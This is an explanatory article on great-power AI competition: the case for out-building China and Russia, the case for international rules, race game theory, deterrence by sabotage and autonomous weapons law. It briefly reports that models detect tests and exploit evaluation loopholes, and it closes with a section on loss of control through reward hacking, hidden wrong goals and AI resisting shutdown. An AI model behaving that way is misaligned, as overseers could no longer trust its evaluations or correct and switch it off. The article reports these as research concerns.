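# Great-power competition over AI: the case for out-building China and Russia, the case for international rules, and the evidence on racing and safety

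## What the powers are competing over

Large states, chiefly the United States and China and to a lesser degree Russia, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and use them for economic and military purposes. This competition took shape in the mid-2010s and has intensified since 2023. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about how states should respond. One camp holds that leadership in AI will decide the contest, so the United States must out-build China and Russia by producing more chips, data centres, electricity, models and military systems. The other holds that a race endangers every side, including the winner, and that states would do better under agreed rules. Much of the disagreement is about whether competition leads developers and states to spend less on making their systems safe.

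### Models, compute and superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write, program and analyse data. Nobody has settled where the frontier begins. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to the best existing models, on capability combined with severe risk to public safety, and on the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses capability alone, with no numerical threshold, and treats the boundary as moving with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. A regulator can measure computation, but a threshold based on it becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. A definition based on capability avoids this problem but requires someone to test the models.

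Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count the software and infrastructure around the chips in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts worked on. Compute is central to the rivalry because, for at least a decade, developers have fairly consistently built better models by using more of it. Chips are also physical goods, so a government can stop them at the border. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or models to named countries, depend on that.

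Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. AI systems that help with AI research produce better AI systems, which help more, and the same loop could improve chips and how they are made. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper notes that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it has already arrived. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would slow AI's economic effect however fast research advances.

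If superintelligence arrived suddenly, its first owner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this idea took hold in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would come abruptly. The case for a sprint depends on abruptness more than its advocates tend to stress. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, notes that gradual gains would probably spread across borders and give rivals time to spy or intervene, so a front-runner might never pull away.

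On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, gives the new term the statutory meaning of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. That would include an online shop's recommendation software, so a US official who speaks of "SI" may simply mean AI. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jowi Morales warned of confusion because researchers reserve the word for AI superior to people at every conceivable task.

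### Five contests under one word

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, counts at least five races between the United States and China. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 misleadingly refers to only one in its opening, which claims that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security).

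| Contest | What leading would mean | Kahl and Mitre's reading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Owning the first system that matches people at most cognitive work | A fragile US lead, with the best Chinese models only months behind |
| Adopting AI in armed forces | Faster intelligence work and decisions, and capable autonomous systems | A structural advantage for China, where the state mandates civil-military fusion |
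| Adopting AI across the economy | Higher productivity in factories, logistics, health care and finance | US firms ahead in software and behind in manufacturing |
| Supplying the world's AI | Other countries running on one's own chips, data centres and standards | US investment favours wealthy partners; China offers subsidised, "good enough" systems elsewhere |
| Cutting corners | Nothing that a state would want | Temptation on both sides |

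Cutting corners is a possible by-product of the other contests, though no state sets out to win it. Bengio and colleagues use the usual name, a race to the bottom, for competition that drives actors to reduce safety precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step to gain an advantage. The other contests may not all produce it equally. A laboratory that fears arriving second at AGI has a motive to shorten its tests, while a company selling AI to hospitals has some motive to lengthen them, because customers abandon products that fail.

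The United States and China may be competing for different things. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, writes that an American preoccupation with AGI has drawn hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, while Chinese firms compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. It is unclear whether China is ahead in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites surveys with conflicting results, which depend on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use. A claim that one country "leads in AI" therefore means little unless it specifies in what respect.

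### Arms races, technology races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rival states build up military power in response to each other, and a gain in relative power for one is by definition a loss for the other. A technology race also includes commerce, where both sides can gain, as when a firm in one country buys a cheaper and better tool from a firm in another. Competition over AI is both kinds of race, because banks and air forces use the same chips and often the same models.

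Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* draws a finer distinction among four kinds of race. In a simple race, the finish line is a benchmark and the lead changes monthly. In an arms race, competitors rely mainly on secrecy and on denying technology to their rivals. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. A platform race never ends, because competitors are trying to get as many developers and countries as possible to build on their systems. Refusing to sell chips to a rival makes sense in an arms race, where the rival's loss is one's own gain, but in a platform race it loses a customer and gives the rival a reason to build a substitute.

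A state can start an arms race without intending harm, because the steps it takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. AI can worsen this security dilemma in two ways. First, Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability as analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Second, some analysts worry that very advanced AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence able to stop every missile, and so remove the threat of retaliation that has deterred nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Even if he is right, fear of losing the ability to retaliate can make a government quicker to strike in a crisis.

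### Two games that look alike

Writers on both sides often describe the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back on dangerous AI and racing. The numbers below are illustrative; higher is better, and the US payoff comes first.

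| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, though both would have gotten 10 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

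Changing each 12 to a 2 produces a trust game, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. *The Manhattan Trap* uses these payoffs and argues for the lower number because a lone winner would still risk war, losing control of its own system, and having a few people at home seize the power that system confers.

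The change alters how much reassurance a state needs. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint therefore has the higher average payoff once p exceeds one ninth, about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one half. In a trust game, verification (checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement) can therefore be imperfect and still make restraint worthwhile, provided that both governments think a race would be very bad. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection achieves nothing without a penalty, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing.

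The game the powers are in depends on their leaders' beliefs, and leaders may race to build superintelligence even if they believe it is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example. A US government believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. It therefore builds, and would abstain only if it were more confident in China's restraint or thought losing control was more likely.

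### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the time, money, staff and compute that a developer or state devotes to making AI systems safe, and the speed it gives up to do so. Intentions are hard to observe, so evidence has to come from things that can be documented.

Testing time is the period before release when staff and outsiders examine a finished model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. A developer that tests a more capable model for fewer days than its predecessor appears to have cut back, but days are an imperfect measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a longer test can reveal less than a short one used to. Staff can mean the number of people whose main work is safety, or their share of the workforce. If a company doubles its safety team while tripling its total headcount,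 the number rises but the share falls. Compute can also be measured as a total or a share, and it is harder to classify because work that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully serves both safety and sales. Money is in principle the easiest to compare, provided that a developer publishes a separate safety budget.

Delayed and cancelled releases are the most telling sign of caution, because the company loses revenue and falls behind its rivals. They also need careful interpretation, since a company whose product is late for ordinary reasons may attribute the delay to caution.

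A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and it amounts to a promise to invest in those safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary. Developers show whether they will keep that promise when a model crosses a threshold and they either pay for the safeguard or rewrite the policy. Governments show their investment in safety through the budget and staff of public testing institutes, the time that armed forces allow for trials, and any systems they hold back from service.

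### The three states

The United States has the companies that Kahl and Mitre described as leading in 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Private firms pay for most of the building. The government's main tool against China is its control over advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

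China combines state planning with private developers. In 2017 Beijing set out to create an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030, and its armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The state-run press disputes the American framing. For example, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), a Beijing Review column, discusses whether leading powers can compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation. The column is stronger evidence of the message Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese laboratories are doing.

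Russia matters in this competition mostly because of its armed forces. Its Military-Industrial Commission approved plans to draw 30 percent of the country's combat power from remote-controlled and AI-enabled robots by 2030. Russia and Ukraine have both used AI in their war, and Russia has rejected a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Its nuclear arsenal also gives it a stake in any technology that might undermine deterrence, however its own AI models rank.

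### Timeline

- July 2017: China publishes its national plan for AI development to 2030.
- September 2017: Vladimir Putin tells Russian students that the leader in AI will become "ruler of the world".
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
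- July 2025: The Trump administration releases its AI Action Plan.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen and, by the US Treasury secretary's account to CNBC, agree that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

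### What the evidence has to settle

Leading in AI may not decide the contest between the powers. If followers catch up within months, or if adoption matters more than invention, rushing to develop the most advanced systems brings little advantage. The case for out-building rivals would then have to rest on industrial and military capacity rather than on being first.

Evidence that racing reduces safety would include shorter safety tests, smaller shares of staff, compute and money for safety work, and releases that a more cautious developer would have stopped. If competition were found to have no effect on these, the case against racing would lose one of its main arguments, though the danger of war would remain.

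Someone who accepts every danger of a race may still choose to race if rules cannot hold between states that distrust each other and cannot easily see what AI systems the other is training.

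## The argument for out-building China and Russia

Many of those who want the United States to out-build its rivals agree that advanced AI is dangerous. They think it would be more dangerous in Beijing's hands, and they doubt that any agreement would keep it out of them. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI converts into economic and military power.
2. A lead in AI compounds, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.
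3. Rivals will not restrain themselves, whatever the United States does.
4. It matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship leads.
5. The way to lead is to build fastest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended all five in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that is probably the fullest statement of the case. Other advocates tend to defend only some of them, and they disagree sharply about what building fastest requires.

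### How AI becomes power

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 members that published its final report in 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, and wrote that the United States could not defend itself against them without AI throughout its own forces. The commission also argued, in the report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, that the country with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. The Trump administration combined the military and economic arguments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race". It predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem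 will set global standards and benefit both economically and militarily.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes how AI can affect national power by changing how well a state deters and fights, how many resources it has, and how well its government understands a changing situation.

Aschenbrenner makes a much stronger claim. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of two or three years would give as large a technological advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of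 20 to 30 years.

Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also has to claim that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a nuclear arsenal before anyone could use it. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Together these would amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

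James Fearon explains why he doubts this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

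AI could cancel this effect only by enabling a first strike that left no weapons to retaliate with, or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps all going right, and nobody could rehearse it. Fearon argues that without test data, even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. The defender could also make the strike harder by using decoys or moving its submarines into lakes such as Baikal and Qinghai, where submarine hunters could not reach them. Even if missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices along drug-trafficking routes.

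Aschenbrenner allows that AI could produce weapons nobody can yet imagine, including a way to deactivate nuclear arms remotely. Fearon answers that if AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, there is no way to compare policies. He adds that racing for such power would make no sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues think Fearon discounts superintelligence too easily. They point out that viruses were also once hard to conceive of, which did not make them improbable.

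Fearon has the stronger case on the specific methods Aschenbrenner lists, since each has a plausible countermeasure. But he accepts much of the premise, including that AI could decide wars against states without nuclear weapons and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks a lead in AI is valuable in the way a lead in drones or aircraft is, which justifies investment but not a dangerous race to be first.

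### Whether a lead compounds

A lead in AI could compound through research or through markets. Aschenbrenner thinks that in an intelligence explosion, a few months of research could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Ron Wright, who co-founded a coalition of AI businesses, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that developers write tools for one country's chips and models, governments buy systems that work with those tools, and changing supplier becomes expensive.

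Aschenbrenner stresses that theft could wipe out a research lead. He thinks someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas behind AGI in an hour-long call. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold its abilities, would not have to train its own model. It could begin an intelligence explosion from the stolen copy, and by taking fewer precautions it might reach superintelligence first. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of Google's trade secrets in 2024. Anthropic did not claim to have protection against sophisticated non-state attackers until May 2025. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the laboratories, because otherwise much of what America spends on research also benefits China.

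The American lead in models had shrunk by late 2025, from one or two years to about six months according to Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, in the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). The United States was much further ahead in computing power, with about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute in the country or run by American companies, against about 15 percent for China. An advocate can reply that a lead in models will start to compound only when AI does most of the research. That may be true, but then the premise that a lead compounds is a forecast, and the record up to 2025 does not support it.

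### Whether rivals would hold back

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that America's adversaries will keep building military AI while Americans debate whether to build it. Schmidt and Work pointed to China's declared ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. Aschenbrenner compared China in 2024 to Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT caught Google unprepared. Google was a serious competitor again within a year and a half, and he expected the same of China once its leaders grasped what AGI would mean for their power.

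He also argues that an arms-control treaty would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. But if being a few months ahead on superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheats gains everything, and each side will race for fear that the other is cheating. This reasoning depends on a lead being decisive. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a state gains less by cheating, and a treaty becomes easier to keep.

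Some officials make the milder claim that China will negotiate, but only while it is behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that Beijing was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a press report on the website of Senator Jim Banks' office. Bessent was one of the administration's leading officials on AI, and his explanation is hard to check, since China's leaders might also be willing to talk because they fear accidents or hope to ease chip controls.

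A rival that won't slow its own AI development may also not accept losing the race. Brundage warns that a state might attack another to stop it from acquiring AI that could neutralise the attacker's nuclear deterrent. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the ideas and contacts that kept them from such a step, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

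Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules against the spread of superintelligence. But a country with complete dominance could later break its promise, and Beijing would know this when it received the offer.

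### Sabotage as deterrence

Schmidt tried to make use of this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In 2021 Schmidt had written that America "must win" the AI competition with China, but the paper argues against an American crash programme to monopolise superintelligence, because rivals would try to stop it.

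Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if these failed it could attack power plants or data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the bid. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the great powers are already roughly in it. They would stabilise it by making clear how responses would escalate and by placing data centres far from cities. They still want the United States to compete, for instance by making more chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces.

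The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research. Sabotage might also only delay a project, whereas nuclear retaliation would devastate the attacker. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work".

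The threat also depends on what China expects to lose. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts with the premise that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence. That would mean the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. China's leaders have little reason to risk war over an American data centre if they agree with Fearon, but a strong one if they agree with Aschenbrenner. The belief that makes a sprint attractive to Americans would therefore also make an attack more likely if China's leaders shared it.

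### Which political system leads

Schmidt and Work called the contest a "values competition" and described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a chilling precedent. Senator Jim Banks goes further and calls the contest a "moral race". People increasingly learn about the world through digital systems, and Kahl worries that if China supplied the world's AI, its models would spread the Communist Party's habits of censorship and propaganda.

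Aschenbrenner argues that a dictatorship with advanced AI might last indefinitely. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or stage a coup. A ruler with an obedient robot army would not need them, and AI could screen every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it lets a society find and correct its mistakes. His argument does not assume that American values are correct, and he says he does not know what the right values are.

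A robot army would be just as obedient to an American president or the head of an AI company. Fearon cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe how the leader of a frontier AI project, a head of state or a group of officers could seize power with AI systems loyal only to them. A democracy that won the race could stop being one as a result. Aschenbrenner recognises the temptation to seize power and hopes that America's constitutional system would contain it.

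Advocates can fairly reply that courts, elections and a free press give the United States some protection that China lacks. But those institutions have never had to restrain someone who did not need soldiers and officials to cooperate. The premise therefore supports an American lead only if the United States also limits who can command its most powerful AI. A rushed, secret programme would make those limits harder to enforce.

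### Why Russia is named

Advocates of out-building have long quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world as proof that America's rivals see AI as a route to domination. He also said that nobody should gain a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader, which quotations often omit. His full remarks show that he thought AI was important and feared that another country would control it, but they give little evidence of what Russia can build.

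The arguments about chips, data centres and frontier models are almost entirely about China. When Aschenbrenner asks who could match the United States, he examines China's chipmaking, electricity and espionage, and mentions Putin only as one source of a dangerous international situation. Russia belongs in the argument because of its army and nuclear weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes a nuclear order once led by the United States and Russia in which China is now a third major power, and examines how AI may affect the nuclear forces of all three.

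Russia also provides some evidence of how a nuclear power reacts when it fears losing its deterrent. Fearon notes that American missile defence, and the US withdrawal from the treaty limiting it, appear to have contributed to Russia's development of weapons that such defences cannot stop, including Poseidon, an uncrewed, long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. If the United States used AI to build a better missile shield, Russia could respond in the same way without leading in AI, and training larger models would not solve that problem. Russia's use of AI in Ukraine gives the United States a reason to adopt AI in its own forces, which is a different policy from racing to AGI.

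### Four ways to build a lead

Advocates also disagree about what kind of race they are in. The Action Plan promises to win "just like we won the space race", whereas NSCAI's *Final Report* says the contest is not like the race to the moon. A moon race ends when somebody lands, but if competition over AI has no such finish, a country needs to keep its advantage for decades, and a sprint may use up resources it will need later.

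One group mainly wants the United States to build more. Aschenbrenner thinks that electricity will limit the largest data centres more than chips will. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew. The White House therefore wants faster permits for data centres and less regulation of AI. A second group, which includes Banks and Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, stresses denying chips to China. Mast argues that even a six-day lead would matter, because Americans could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before China could exploit them.

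Others want to sell American technology as widely as possible. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the consultancy American Global Strategies, argues that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will need a significant presence in the Chinese market. Wright adds that foreign sales pay for American research. He wants to keep controls on the most sensitive technology, but says the 2022 chip restrictions spurred China to become self-sufficient. The companies in his coalition would gain from more exports. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website lists a July 2025 order to promote exports of American AI technology, so official policy is to export the technology as well as build it.

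A fourth approach gives priority to using AI. Schmidt and Work wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and they saw a shortage of skilled people as the government's greatest obstacle. Karp and Zamiska, whose company Palantir does defence work, want software engineers to turn from consumer products to national defence. A commission of business and policy figures concluded in the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (June 2026) that developing frontier models is not enough. It gave adoption equal priority and said that leadership would depend on allies and on public trust in AI's safety. Its members included executives from Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic, all of which stand to profit from wider adoption.

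The United States can build AI and adopt it at the same time, though the two efforts compete for money and attention. It has to choose between denying chips to China and selling them there, and that choice depends largely on whether a lead in AI compounds through research or through markets. Someone who calls for the United States to "win the AI race" may support either policy.

### Spending a lead on safety

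Aschenbrenner believes that a large American lead is the best hope for safety. He writes that at a critical moment in the intelligence explosion, developers might need to pause for six months to check that they can trust their systems, and to divert much of their compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals that people intend. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so he expects that it would race on regardless. He adds that only a leader could persuade or compel others to accept safety rules afterwards.

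This is the main reply to the charge that out-building sacrifices safety. It makes sense, but it works only if the lead is large and its holder knows how large it is and uses it for safety.

A six-month pause would have used up the entire American lead in models, as Kahl estimated it in November 2025. The United States has a larger lead in computing power, which might let it recover the lost time. But if a rival stole the paused model, the rival could continue developing it while the Americans were still testing.

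The size of a lead is hard to know because developers do not reveal all their unreleased models, and analysts can estimate a rival's chips more easily than its algorithms. A government that overestimates its lead may pause for too long and lose it, while one that underestimates its lead will see no room to pause. Officials who have to guess will probably worry more about losing than about skipping a precaution, especially after years of warnings about China.

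American companies might not use even a large, measurable lead over China to slow down, because the lead would belong to the country and not to any one company. Kahl lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as competitors in the same race. If one of them stops for six months, it may lose its place to another American company while China is still far behind. They could all slow down together only under a government order or an agreement among themselves, and a government order conflicts with the deregulation that many advocates of out-building want.

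A country that leads in AI may treat its lead as a reason to avoid even modest precautions. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order that would have asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to a report on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which was also voluntary.

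How a country gains its lead also matters. Better laboratory security widens the lead without reducing testing, and so do chip controls if they work. A developer that gets ahead by shortening its tests has to use some of the time it gained to restore the precautions it dropped.

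## The argument for international rules

People who want international rules for AI make three arguments, often together. Humanitarian lawyers argue that armed forces must keep AI weapons within the law of war, and that this requires a new treaty. Researchers who worry about superintelligence argue that a race would harm even the country that won it. China's government argues that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance and that developing countries should have more say. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and they lead to different agreements. A moratorium on superintelligence, for example, would not restrict armed drones.

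### Weapons and the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what armed forces may attack and by what means. It applies to every weapon, old or new. The International Committee of the Red Cross worries most about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The drone's software compares camera and heat-sensor data with a stored profile of such vehicles, and nobody confirms the target before the drone strikes.

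The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and to attack only military targets. It also protects medical vehicles and soldiers who surrender. An armoured ambulance may match a drone's target profile as well as a troop carrier does, and a crew holding up a white cloth beside their vehicle barely changes the vehicle's heat signature.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A road may be empty when a commander launches a drone, but forty minutes later a bus full of evacuees could stop there beside a troop carrier. A soldier watching would have to weigh the passengers' lives against the value of destroying the carrier. A programmer cannot make that judgment in advance, because the carrier's value depends on the state of the battle at that moment.

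If the drone then destroys the bus, it is hard to hold any one person accountable. The state that used the drone is responsible under international law, but courts generally convict a person of a war crime only if they intended it or knew what would happen. The commander did not know about the bus. The programmer wrote the software years earlier, and the manufacturer sold a weapon that usually worked.

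The commander could reduce all of these problems by limiting the search to ten minutes over empty desert, or by having someone monitor the weapon and call off the strike if necessary. In 2021 the Red Cross asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to set limits of this kind on the rest, by type of target, area, duration and scale. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate the others.

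Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, makes a broader case in her book *The AI Military Race* (2023). According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, she argues that military AI already affects peace and relations between states, and that the world urgently needs norms based on what she calls "common good governance". The book describes a decade of diplomacy over "killer robots", in which she took part. In *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (2021), Garcia accused the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence of repeating "an outdated story line" when it called for competition with China. She asked the United States to lead in using AI for the good of humanity.

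Opponents of a treaty reply that existing law already covers these weapons, and that a drone without fear or anger might kill fewer civilians than a soldier would. The second point may be true of a drone hunting tanks in a desert. But governments disagree about how much human control existing law requires, and competition gives them a reason to require less. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so an army whose drones choose their own targets can keep attacking when an enemy that relies on pilots cannot. The enemy then has a reason to field similar drones before it finishes testing them.

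A treaty would not bind states that refused to join, and Russia has rejected a ban. States that did join might have to fight at some disadvantage. Humanitarian law already requires this, since an army may not bomb hospitals even if its enemy does. The harder problem is that a government willing to break existing law may break the treaty as well.

### Losing, war and loss of control

The legal argument would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. The argument from self-interest is about AGI and superintelligence and is meant to persuade leaders who care only about their own country. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a country that races: it could lose, it could end up at war, and people could lose control of the AI.

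At most one country can win a race for AI, and it might not be the United States. The United States could also provoke China into racing, because China's leaders might feel forced to race if they came to believe that America was doing so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two powers are racing yet, because neither has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons and Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. But China's calm public statements are weaker evidence of its intentions than they seem, since a government that wanted to race in secret would make them too.

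War could begin by mistake as well as through a deliberate attack on a rival's AI project. Military AI speeds up fighting and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, so a state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might let AI decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation would appeal most to weaker states that were losing ground. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers AI in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Both sides may also go to war expecting to win if each has secretly disabled some of the other's forces with cyberattacks.

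Sarah Kreps argues instead, in the Perry World House volume, that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. Some scholars also think AI could make wars that start from misjudgement less common, because it may be less prone to human emotion and error. But leaders would gain that benefit only once they had AI they could trust, and the pressure of a race would begin well before then.

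Loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a system does in training but not why, so a system with the wrong goals may behave well until people start to rely on it. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, because gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues do not treat this outcome as certain. They quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

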